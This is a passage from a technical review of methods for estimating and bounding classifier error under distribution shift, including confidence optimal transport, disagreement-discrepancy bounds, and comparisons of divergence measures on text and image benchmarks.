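If the class proportions are unchanged, COT also has a guarantee that does not depend on the quality of the probabilities. Suppose the share of inputs that the classifier labels "cat" is 20 percentage points too high. At least 20% of its answers must then be wrong. COT must give at least 20% of inputs a label other than the classifier's answer, and each of these costs at least 0.5, because any class other than the most probable one has a probability of at most 0.5. The estimated error is therefore at least 10%. Average confidence, by contrast, predicts an error of 0 for a classifier that is certain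 of every answer, however far the proportions of its answers are from the true class proportions.

Lu and colleagues also propose COTT, a variant with a threshold. They run the matching on labelled source data and choose the threshold so that the share of matches with costs at or above it equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target matches with costs at or above the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, two of the three photographs would count as errors, so the estimated error would be 67%. Counting helps because even on a very difficult target many matches have costs near zero, which pull the average down.

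### How accurate the estimates were

Lu and colleagues tested both methods on eleven datasets, after adjusting each classifier's probabilities to match its accuracy on source data. The table gives the MAE in points for some of these datasets. The "thresholded confidence" column shows results for the method of Garg and colleagues, which counts target inputs whose confidence score falls below a threshold set on source data. "New subtypes" means, for example, that the training dogs were golden retrievers and the target dogs are huskies.

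| Target | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.1 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 29.61 | 9.49 | 15.9 | 5.46 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.8 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
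| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.54 | 2.3 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT was more accurate than average confidence on every dataset. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the R² between estimated and true error, averaged across three networks, was 0.994 for COT and 0.828 for average confidence. COTT's gains were largest where accuracy fell most. On some versions of Nonliving-26, thresholded confidence predicted an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%.

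Most of these tests satisfy the assumption of unchanged class proportions by construction, since the CIFAR, ImageNet and subtype benchmarks have the same proportions in source and target. The other four datasets, including the last three in the table, come from real applications and contain label shift. COT was the best method on one of them and COTT on none.

The computation is manageable even for large targets, which Lu and colleagues split into batches of 10,000 that take about ten seconds each. A shorter version of the work, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), reports that batches of 2,000 were enough. It describes its formulation as "mostly based on heuristics and empirical observations", and the later, longer paper supplied the proofs.

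### When the class proportions change

COT counts a change in class proportions as error. If the three photographs in the example all show cats, the classifier has made no mistakes, but COT still estimates its error at 50%.

Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that was trained on X-rays of which 0.1% showed the disease and that flags 5% of patients in January. If all its predictions are correct and made with full confidence, its true error is 0. But COT can assign the pneumonia label to only 0.1% of patients, so it must assign the healthy label to the other 4.9% who were flagged, at a transport cost of 1 each. It therefore estimates the error at 4.9%.

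Label shift can also make COT underestimate the error. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source data, but 90% of the target inputs belong to the first. If a classifier assigns half the target inputs to each class with full confidence, its predictions match the source proportions, so COT estimates an error of 0, even though at least 40% of the predictions are wrong.

Lu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this situation. The estimated error is at least half the mismatch between predicted and true class proportions, minus the change in class proportions from source to target. In the last example, the mismatch and the change are both 40%, so the lower bound is −20%, which is uninformative because the estimated error can't be negative.

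Lu and colleagues also tested small changes in class proportions, drawn at random around the original ones. With ten equal classes, this typically moves each class's share by about 4 percentage points. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the MAE of COTT rose from 1.7 to 4.0 and that of COT from 2.17 to 2.76, while thresholded confidence stayed near 3. On Living-17, another benchmark with new subtypes, the MAE of COTT rose from 5.53 to 9.31, but thresholded confidence was worse, at 11.48. Lu and colleagues conclude that their methods remain the best under mild label shift. This is true of most of their benchmarks, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 COTT no longer had the lowest error.

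On CivilComments, they attribute COTT's overestimate to label shift. Its MAE there was three times that of average confidence.

An engineer who knows the target's class proportions can use them in place of the source's. If a hospital's discharge records show that 5% of January patients had pneumonia, COT can set the share of pneumonia labels to 5%, and its estimate for the perfect detector falls from 4.9% to 0.

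## Divergences built around the classifier in use

The HΔH-divergence ranges over every pair of classifiers in H, but an engineer usually has only one classifier to deploy. In the earlier threshold example, source inputs lay between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 0.5 and 1. A classifier with threshold 0.5 had a target error of 0.2 when the correct threshold was 0.6, and one with threshold 0.3 made no errors on the target when the correct threshold was 0.4. The bound on target error was 0.6 in both cases. Several methods therefore fix the classifier in use and search only for the other member of the pair.

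### The disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers h and g as

D(h, g) = T(h, g) − S(h, g),

where T(h, g) and S(h, g) are, as before, the shares of target and source inputs on which h and g disagree. Given a trained classifier h, they search H for the g with the largest D(h, g), which means a g that agrees with h on source data and disagrees with it on target data. They call g the critic. If the critic's answers were the correct labels, D(h, g) would be exactly the accuracy drop of h.

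In the threshold example, both classifiers put every target input in class 1. The worst critic for each has its threshold at 1 and puts practically every input in class 0, so it disagrees with them on the whole target. On the source, it disagrees with the first classifier on the 50% of inputs above 0.5, so D is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It disagrees with the second on the 70% above 0.3, so D is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Adding the source error of 0.1 gives bounds of 0.6 and 0.4. Each bound is still 0.4 above the true target error, but the bounds now rank the two classifiers correctly.

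Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, had already defined the same maximum and called it disparity discrepancy. Their bound on target error contains λ, the ideal joint error. Rosenfeld and Garg replace λ with a different condition and compute the resulting bound for deep networks.

### The bound, step by step

Suppose that a single rule f gives the correct label of every input in both domains. The derivation has three steps.

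1. The error of h is its rate of disagreement with f, so T(h) = S(h) + D(h, f). This is an identity and loses nothing, but computing D(h, f) would require target labels.
2. Assume that the critic g found by training satisfies D(h, f) ≤ D(h, g). Then T(h) ≤ S(h) + D(h, g), and anyone can estimate the right-hand side from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
3. Measure S(h) and D(h, g) on n source and m target inputs that played no part in training, and add a term for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds after adding √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)).

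The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of small independent contributions is likely to be from its expected value. A target input contributes 1/m if h and g disagree on it and 0 otherwise. A source input contributes 1/n if h is wrong and g agrees with h, −1/n if h is right and g disagrees with h, and 0 otherwise.

In the HΔH theorem, the sampling term for the Amazon reviews was about 9, or 900 points. With the same 5,500 reviews per domain and the same δ of 0.05, the new term is 3.7 points. It does not depend on the VC dimension of H because the critic is fixed before the held-out inputs are used.

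Suppose a classifier has 8% error on 5,000 source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of those and on 20% of 5,000 target inputs. D is 20 − 3 = 17 points. With δ = 0.01 the sampling term is 4.8 points, so the target error is at most 8 + 17 + 4.8 = 29.8%. This bound is in accuracy points and needs no reference domains.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, makes fuller use of the source labels by taking the largest value of T(h, g) − S(g) over all g in H, which subtracts the critic's source error instead of its source disagreement with h. Adding λ gives a valid bound on target error. With two classes, T(h, g) − S(g) is lower than S(h) + D(h, g) for any critic g, by twice the share of source inputs that h and g both get wrong.

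### The condition in place of a small λ

If f belongs to H and the search finds the best critic, the condition in step 2 holds automatically. Otherwise, it requires some critic in H to be at least as damaging to h as the true labels. No classifier in H has to be accurate on both domains. Rosenfeld and Garg consider the condition reasonable because nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail. They note that if someone did, test accuracies would be exactly 0%.

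The drawback is that the bound can be pessimistic when the source labels don't determine the correct target labels. In the earlier example, fur and background identify the bear equally well in the source photographs but always conflict in the zoo photographs. If the classifier in use relies on fur, a critic that relies on background agrees with it on every source photograph and disagrees on every zoo photograph, so the bound is 100%, although the classifier makes no mistakes. If the classifier relies on background, the bound is again 100% but exact, and unlabelled photographs cannot distinguish this case from the first.

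The condition also depends on f being the same in both domains. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, every critic has a D of 0, so a classifier with 5% source error has a bound of 5% but a target error of 95%. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) restore the missing term, λ, by replacing f with the best joint classifier in H, which gives T(h) ≤ S(h) + D(h, g) + λ. They set λ to 0 in their experiments, as Rosenfeld and Garg implicitly do.

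Domain-adversarial training, the method behind DANN, can make the condition fail. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier that labels an input "target" where the critic disagrees with h and "source" elsewhere. With equal numbers of inputs from both domains, its accuracy is (1 + D)/2, so its PAD is 2D. If training has reduced every such domain classifier to near-chance accuracy, D is near 0 for every critic, whatever the true error. In Zhao and colleagues' example of the shifted intervals, the bound on the aligned inputs would be 0% and the error 100%.

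With enough target labels, one can check the condition afterwards, because it is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error. If the measured target error is below the bound by a wide enough margin, the condition must have held, unless the sample was very improbable. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this test with an allowed error probability of one in a million, on models trained without domain-adversarial methods and targets with at least 500 inputs. It confirmed the condition for 55.7% of the shifts when the critic used the network's features and for 25.7% when it used only the network's class scores. A tight bound rarely exceeds the measured error by the required margin, which is about 10 points with 5,000 inputs per domain, so the lower figure isn't evidence of more failures. The test can't be run on a new target without labels.

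### Training the critic

Estimating discrepancies of this kind can be computationally intractable even for simple classes, as Stavropoulos notes, so Rosenfeld and Garg search approximately:

1. Freeze the trained network and run the source and target inputs through it. Keep either the features from its last hidden layer or its logits, the scores it gives to each class.
2. Record the class that h predicts for every input.
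3. Train a linear classifier on the features or logits, with one loss that rewards agreement with h on source inputs and another that rewards disagreement on target inputs.
4. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest D on held-out data.

For the source they use cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. For the target they minimise log(1 + exp(z)), where z is the critic's score for h's answer minus its average score for the other classes. In their comparison, critics trained with this loss reached an average D of 0.33 on held-out data, compared with 0.17 for critics trained to maximise the ordinary cross-entropy.

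Choosing between features and logits means choosing H. Features can contain information about the domain that is irrelevant to the task, such as the style of a scanner. A critic that uses this information can agree with h on the source and disagree with it everywhere on the target, which pushes the bound towards 100%. This is harder to do with logits. Rosenfeld and Garg also shrank H by keeping only the main directions in which the features vary. This tightened the bounds, but when they kept too few directions, the true error exceeded many of the bounds.

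If the search finds too small a D, the bound will be too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with three or more classes, the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. To maximise D, a critic should disagree with h on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes, the loss instead favours agreement on inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source.

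Marchant and colleagues propose minimising −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to h's answer, and prove that this removes the fault. Their loss gave the largest D in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Its advantage grew when they deliberately altered the target data to make the bound fail.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections, including satellite photographs, tissue slides, DomainNet and benchmarks that test on new subtypes of each class. They trained networks in five ways, including two domain-adversarial methods, DANN and the related CDAN. The table compares the bound (at δ = 0.01) with three confidence-based estimators and COT, Lu and colleagues' transport estimate. "Held" is the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than the predicted error, and MAE is in percentage points.

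| Method | Held, ordinary training | MAE | Held, domain-adversarial | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 | 3% | 10.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.6 | 2% | 10.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 29% | 6.7 | 13% | 8.5 |
| COT | 26% | 7.0 | 17% | 8.1 |
| Disagreement bound, features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 99% | 14.9 | 75% | 9.5 |
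| Logits, without sampling term | 76% | 8.9 | 43% | 6.4 |

An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would have held on about half the shifts. The four rivals held on far fewer, so they systematically underestimate the error, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that the underestimate grows with the true error. The disagreement bound with logits almost always held after ordinary training, but it was more than twice as far from the true error as thresholded confidence. The shifts include some where accuracy fell by 70 points. After domain-adversarial training, the bound with logits failed on a quarter of the shifts, as expected from the argument about domain classifiers.

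Adding a margin to the error estimates of competing methods also makes them less likely to overstate accuracy. For each collection, Rosenfeld and Garg used the other collections to learn a fixed number of points to add to a method's error estimate. With a target of 95%, thresholded confidence then did not overstate accuracy on 94.4% of shifts, and its MAE was 15.0, about the same as the disagreement bound's. When it did overstate accuracy, it did so by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the disagreement bound. Learning the margin requires labelled shifts, which the disagreement bound does not need.

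The bound may fail more often than its 99% confidence level implies. Rosenfeld and Garg found a failure rate of at most δ in their experiments. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments, the failure rate exceeded δ for small δ, whether they used their own loss or the original. This may be because they included networks trained with DANN and CDAN, which Rosenfeld and Garg had left out of that check.

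### Discounting disagreement where the domains overlap

The critic can increase D by disagreeing with h even on inputs where the source labels show that h is accurate. Suppose film reviews make up 10% of the source and 15% of the target, and h gets 2% of them wrong. A critic that disagrees with h on every film review adds 15 − 10 = 5 points to D, so the bound allows for a 5-point loss of accuracy. If film reviews themselves haven't changed, the extra ones add only 0.1 points of error.

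Mishra and Liu call their remedy overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, or ODD. They train a domain classifier on the same features or logits and multiply each target input's disagreement loss by its probability of coming from the target. An ideal domain classifier gives the film reviews a probability of 15/(10 + 15) = 0.6. Their weight in the target loss falls from 15 to 9, below the source weight of 10, so the best critic now agrees with h on them. For two classes, the discount changes the best critic's answer only on inputs that are between 1 and about 1.6 times as common in the target as in the source. Mishra and Liu leave the source loss at full weight, because discounting both would leave the critic indifferent where the datasets overlap.

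Mishra and Liu's proof assumes that, within the overlap, h's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. The film reviews break this assumption slightly, with 0.3% of the target and 0.2% of the source. In 4,000 artificial datasets, Mishra and Liu found that the difference between the two shares stayed close to zero. For a given critic, their bound is no tighter than the original, and the gain comes from training a less pessimistic critic.

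They repeated the tests on nearly the same image collections and added CivilComments.

| Critic's inputs | Training of h | MAE, original | MAE, ODD | Held, original | Held, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.9 | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Features | Ordinary | 28.4 | 25.4 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Logits | Domain-adversarial | 8.8 | 7.4 | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| Features | Domain-adversarial | 18.9 | 16.6 | 100% | 93.3% |

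With logits and ordinary training, ODD reduced the MAE by about 3 points, but its bound failed on 6.6% of shifts, although δ = 0.01 allows only 1%. Most of these failures were small. Where ODD failed and the original bound held, ODD overstated accuracy by about 2.5 points on average. The improvement was largest where target accuracy was high, which is where Mishra and Liu suggest the domains overlap most. Where a domain classifier makes almost no mistakes, as for many of the pairs with a PAD near 2, the weights are close to 1 and ODD differs little from the original bound.

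Marchant and colleagues want their loss to yield the largest possible D, because an underestimate can make the bound false. With ODD, Mishra and Liu deliberately accept a smaller D because they argue that part of the maximum comes from disagreements that the source labels make implausible. A hospital that would rather reject a good classifier than deploy a bad one has reason to prefer the larger D.

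### Disagreement with domain-invariant classifiers

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, had earlier used disagreement to estimate target error rather than bound it. Their second classifiers, called check models, are DANN-type networks with low source error and features that barely differ between the domains. The estimate is the largest disagreement T(h, g) on target inputs over all check models g. To find it, they train one check model, then continue training it to disagree with h on target inputs, with a penalty if its source error or the difference between its features on the two domains rises.

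The estimate's accuracy depends on the check models. For any g, T(h) and T(h, g) differ by at most T(g), by the same argument as in the first step of the HΔH proof. If every check model has a target error of at most 5%, the estimate is off by at most 5 points. But their target error is unknown, and it depends heavily on the network's design. When Chuang and colleagues adapted a digit classifier from MNIST to a version with coloured backgrounds, using too many layers to produce the features made target error 19.8 points higher than at the best depth. A very flexible network can line up the two domains with the classes reversed, as in the shifted intervals example. Chuang and colleagues choose the depth with another round of check models, again without target labels.

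The tests of the estimate covered 12 pairs of digit collections and 6 pairs from Office-31. The two baselines for comparison both start from source error. One adds an approximate HΔH-divergence restricted to classifiers with low source error, and the other adds the drop in average confidence. The table gives the average error in points, with the Pearson correlation in brackets.

| Task and training of h | Check models | HΔH-divergence | Confidence |
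|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, source only | 7.3 (0.88) | 45.0 (0.59) | 40.6 (0.10) |
| Objects, source only | 3.4 (0.995) | 28.1 (0.95) | 10.6 (0.55) |
| Digits, adapted | 4.3 (0.96) | 12.4 (0.69) | 24.2 (0.27) |
| Objects, adapted | 2.1 (0.99) | 11.4 (0.93) | 8.8 (0.46) |

The check models were the most accurate in every row. On objects, the HΔH-divergence was off by 28 points for the source-only classifiers, but its correlation with their error was 0.95. A fitted line could therefore remove much of the 28-point error, though six pairs are too few to establish that.

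Rosenfeld and Garg object that the method needs many settings tuned by hand and does not scale to modern networks. Chuang and colleagues also train for disagreement with h by maximising cross-entropy, the loss that did worst in Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison.

### A distance between datasets or a test of one model

For a fixed h, the largest disagreement discrepancy still behaves much like a distance. It is 0 when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and it is never more than half the HΔH-divergence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that with two classes it is a pseudo-metric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be 0 for two different distributions. Their proof assumes that H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. This makes the discrepancy symmetric because reversing a critic's predictions turns every agreement with h into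 a disagreement and vice versa, so the largest rise in disagreement from source to target equals the largest rise from target to source.

The discrepancy is symmetric only while h stays the same. In practice, swapping the two domains also means training a new classifier on the other one, so the discrepancy can differ by direction, as the drops between the ultrasound datasets CAMUS and EchoNet-Dynamic did. ODD also depends on h, and its discount makes it depend on a trained domain classifier too.

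The estimate by Chuang and colleagues is not a distance, because it can be above 0 when source and target are identical. For example, if h has an error of 10% on both, a perfect check model disagrees with h on 10% of inputs, so the estimate is 10%.

Marchant and colleagues also use critics to test a single model. Their test trains a critic to disagree with the deployed classifier on a small target sample and raises an alarm if the two disagree more than they normally would on source data. They tried it on heart-disease records with samples of only 10 patients. When the critic was trained with their loss, a shifted sample scored higher than an unshifted one about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for an earlier loss.

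A divergence built around one classifier cannot be reused for another. A company with 10 classifiers and 20 target datasets needs 20 PAD values if it computes them on the raw inputs, but 200 disagreement discrepancies. Mishra and Liu trained 30 critics for each bound, which would mean 6,000 critics here. Each critic is only a linear layer, so training them takes modest computation, but all of a classifier's values become obsolete when it is retrained. These methods also require a classifier to exist already. An engineer deciding which of 20 hospitals should supply the training scans can compare them by PAD or a transport distance, but not by disagreement discrepancy, because there is no classifier h yet for a critic to disagree with.

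## How well the distances track measured drops

The results reported so far for each distance come from different domains and different classifiers, so they are hard to compare. It is fairer to compute several measures on the same domain pairs with the same classifiers. Researchers have done this for text and for images, and the results differ between the two.

### Twelve measures on text

Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 measures on 130 pairs of text domains. They trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, for part-of-speech tagging, entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and review sentiment. They correlated each measure with the performance drop.

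Some of these measures compare only how often each word occurs in the two domains. If a word has frequency p in the source and q in the target, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all words. The Rényi divergence has an extra parameter, α, and approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence averages the KL divergences of the two domains' word distributions from their mean, so it is symmetric and stays finite when a word occurs in only one domain.

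KL divergence, unlike JS divergence, depends on the direction of comparison. For example, if the vocabulary consists of "plot" and "lens", which are equally common in the source and have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 in the target, the KL divergence is 0.51 from source to target and 0.37 from target to source. The JS divergence is 0.10 both ways. The accuracy drop also depends on which dataset the classifier is trained on, so an asymmetric measure may predict it better, but the larger divergence does not necessarily go with the larger drop.

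The table gives the correlation with the drop for nine of the measures. Vocabulary overlap measures similarity, so its correlation should be negative. CORAL compares the covariances of two sets of features.

| Measure | Tagging | Entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| KL divergence | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
| JS divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
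| Vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (rational quadratic kernel) | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| CORAL | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

A different measure did best on each task. The Rényi and KL rows are almost identical because Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues set α to 0.99. The high values for sentiment come from only five domains, which give 20 ordered pairs. A symmetric measure takes only 10 different values on those pairs.

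The best correlation on tagging is weak, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.477, so a linear fit accounts for about 23% of the variation in the drops. This is consistent with Elsahar and Gallé's finding that their PAD forecasts on tagging were worse than always guessing the mean drop.

The top result on entity recognition also depends partly on the choice of kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy has a correlation of 0.221 on entity recognition and 0.402 on tagging, so the kernel that does better on entity recognition does worse on tagging. An engineer who has to choose before seeing any drops cannot count on getting the highest correlation for each task.

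Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also questioned whether a dataset is a domain at all. They computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and compare a text's distance to its own dataset with its distance to the nearest other one. Nearly all the scores were slightly negative, so many texts were closer to another dataset than to their own. On sentiment, where the correlations were highest, the JS divergence had a small positive score. They recommend PAD when there are enough examples to train a domain classifier, and the JS divergence as a baseline that takes little compute.

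### Fifty-eight sentiment domains

Pugantsov and McCreadie (2023), in *Divergence-Based Domain Transferability for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested sentiment classification on a much larger scale, with 42 Amazon product categories and 16 Yelp business types. They trained the language model BERT on 1,000 or 25,000 reviews from each domain and applied it unchanged to the other 57, which gave 6,612 combinations. They correlated each measure with the target F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, rather than with the drop, so a useful distance should correlate negatively.

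| Measure | 1,000 source reviews | 25,000 source reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences in word frequency | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| JS divergence | −0.37 | −0.59 |
| Cosine distance between BERT features | −0.31 | −0.58 |
| Rényi divergence | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Wasserstein distance | −0.22 | −0.33 |

The Rényi divergence ranked first with small training sets and fourth in this table with large ones, although the domains were the same. Cosine distance, which was useless for sentiment in the comparison by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, did well here with a different way of averaging the features.

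These correlations are with the target score, not the drop, so some of them reflect how hard the target is. With 1,000 reviews, the skewness of the target's word frequencies, which is computed without the source, had a correlation of −0.38, as strong as that of the JS divergence.

The scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a strong rank correlation here can come from differences of a point or two. Pugantsov and McCreadie fed all the measures to a regression model that ranked which sources to try first for each target, and reached the best average score after 24.9 hours of training instead of 42.4.

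Word statistics can also fail completely on a particular target. In *Predicting the Success of Domain Adaptation in Text Similarity*, Pogrebnyakov and Shaghaghian (2021) used 11 datasets for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. They called a transfer successful if the source model reached at least 80% of the F1 score of a model trained on the target. They then used a classifier to predict success from Rényi and KL divergences, shared vocabulary, dataset sizes and similar features.

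This classifier was right 68% of the time on targets it had not seen in training, where about half of all transfers succeeded. It made no mistakes on three technical forums (Apple, AskUbuntu and Unix), but it was wrong about all ten sources for both PAWS and Quora. PAWS consists of sentence pairs made by scrambling word order, so word frequencies are a poor guide to how hard it is. Every source succeeded on PAWS because a model trained on PAWS itself scored only 0.26, while models trained on other datasets averaged 0.49. No source succeeded on Quora.

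### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

All the regressions above need several labelled domains. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, avoid this by measuring the distance from each single text to the training data. They split that distance into three parts:

- Vocabulary drift is the average of −log P(w) over the content words w of the text, where P(w) is the word's frequency in the training data. Content words are mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
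- Structural drift measures how poorly a model of part-of-speech sequences, fitted to the training data, predicts the sequence in the text.
- Semantic drift is the average cosine distance between a word's features in the text and the same word's features in the training data. It should catch words such as "sick" that change their meaning.

Chang and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, using only labelled source texts, to predict from these three numbers the probability that the classifier gets a text right. Their forecast of target accuracy is the average predicted probability over the target texts.

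They tested this on Amazon reviews split by product category, Amazon reviews split by year, and MNLI. MNLI contains sentence pairs from different sources, and the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) of each forecast as a percentage of the error from assuming no drop. RMSE squares the errors before averaging, so it gives large errors more weight than MAE does.

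| Measure | Product categories | Years | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence of word frequencies | 98.4% | 106.2% | 118.8% |
| Cosine distance, pretrained features | 93.6% | 91.8% | 107.5% |
| Vocabulary drift alone | 51.8% | 105.8% | 81.5% |
| All three drifts | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| Cosine distance, fine-tuned features | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% |

Of these measures, only the three drifts together clearly beat the baseline on all three datasets. The gain in accuracy points was small because the drops were small. Across product categories, accuracy fell by 1.04 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.02, so predicting no drop gives an RMSE of about 1.5 points. The drifts reduce this to about 0.8.

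Fine-tuned features, which come from the classifier after training, gave the worst forecasts on two of the three datasets. In one MNLI case, accuracy fell from 87.9% on telephone conversations to 84.1% on fiction. The forecast from fine-tuned features was off by 7.2 points, and the forecast from the drifts was off by 0.9 points. However, fine-tuned features were by far the best at ranking individual texts. In about 82% of comparisons on new product categories, a text the classifier got right had a smaller fine-tuned distance than one it got wrong, compared with 60% for the three drifts.

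Fine-tuned distances therefore rank the texts well, but the line that converts distance to probability for source texts is wrong for texts from elsewhere. This problem is much larger with images.

### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues compared distances with the difference of confidences (DoC), which is computed only from the classifier's probabilities. DoC is the average confidence on the source minus the average confidence on the target, the same as Elsahar and Gallé's confidence measure.

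Suppose a classifier is 76% accurate on the source with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence on the target is 65%. There are three ways to use these numbers:

1. Take average confidence as the forecast of accuracy, which gives 65%.
2. Take DoC as the forecast of the drop. It is 15 points, which gives 61%.
3. Fit a line from DoC to measured drops on reference domains. If drops there were 1.4 times as large as DoC, the forecast drop is 21 points, which gives 55%.

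Average confidence includes any overconfidence the classifier already has on the source data. DoC subtracts it, and the fitted line also corrects for the extra overconfidence that usually comes with a shift.

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet classifiers, from the early AlexNet to networks trained to resist corruption. For each classifier and measure, they fitted a line on 11 kinds of digital corruption, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. They then tested the lines on eight other corruptions, mostly blurs, and six natural shifts: three newly collected versions of the ImageNet test set, video frames, sketches, and renditions such as art. The table gives the MAE in points. The domain classifier is a linear model trained on the network's features, and its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random target image as more target-like than a random source image.

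| Forecast based on | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| DoC, no fitted line | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC, fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Domain classifier's AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| PAD | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |

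On other corruptions, every measure in the table had less than a quarter of the error of assuming no drop, and the Fréchet distance did as well as DoC. On natural shifts, the Fréchet distance had more than twice the error of DoC, and PAD did worse than assuming no drop.

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong, and accuracy on it fell by 87 points on average. Photographs chosen this way can lie close to ordinary ones and still be misclassified, so distance gives little indication of the drop. PAD's predictions were off by more than 100 points on average, which is possible only if some of the predicted accuracies were below 0% or above 100%. DoC was off by 39 points. Fitting its line on the natural shifts instead of the corruptions reduced the error to 29 points, which is still far too large to base a deployment decision on.

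DoC was also less accurate than average confidence on two of the eight other corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Its advantage shrank for networks trained on corrupted images and disappeared for one of them, probably because such networks lose little accuracy on corruptions, so a line fitted to corruptions predicts the drop on sketches poorly.

### Why the slope does not carry over

Within one family of shifts, distance and accuracy drop rise together, and a line fits them well. For example, as fog gets thicker, the images move farther from the originals and the classifier makes more mistakes. The slope of the line, which is the number of accuracy points lost per unit of distance, depends on what has changed in the images.

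A line fitted on foggy images can therefore predict accuracy drops on sketches poorly, even if the distance ranks several sets of sketches in the right order. The same thing happened when the line fitted on book reviews was applied to the four websites.

The errors also depend on the choice of reference corruptions. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on the blurs and related corruptions instead, the error on natural shifts fell from 20.7 to 13.3 points for the domain classifier's AUC and rose slightly, to 12.6, for the Fréchet distance.

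This also explains why the two domain-classifier measures gave the worst forecasts on the natural shifts, even though only the confidence-based measures correlated better with the drop. Correlation measures how closely the points follow the best line through the natural shifts themselves, and fitting that line requires their labels. The forecasts have to use the line fitted to the corruptions.

The slope varies less between families of shifts for DoC because DoC is already in units of accuracy. If a classifier's confidence always matched its accuracy, the drop would equal DoC and the slope would be 1 in every family. Real classifiers are overconfident on shifted data, so the slope is usually higher, but 1 is still a natural reference value. A Fréchet distance can be converted to accuracy points only after fitting a line.

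The Fréchet distance was more accurate than DoC, however, when the lines were fitted on the natural shifts and tested on the two groups of corruptions. Its errors were 5.6 and 4.5 points, against 7.0 and 9.6 for DoC.

Pooling classifiers can also hide the slope between distance and accuracy drop within each one. Suppose two networks each lose 5, 10 and 15 points of accuracy on the same three datasets. In the first network's features, the datasets lie at distances 10, 20 and 30 from the source. The second network's features have a larger scale, so the distances are 100, 200 and 300. Within each network, distance predicts the drop perfectly. Across all six points, the correlation is only 0.42, and a fitted line has an MAE of 3.2 points, compared with 3.3 for always guessing the mean drop.

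Guillory and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance and the maximum mean discrepancy looked almost uninformative across all 12 networks together, but their correlations rose significantly for a single network, ResNet-18. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues report one correlation per task for models trained on five or eight source domains, so differences in slope between those models may explain part of their low correlations.

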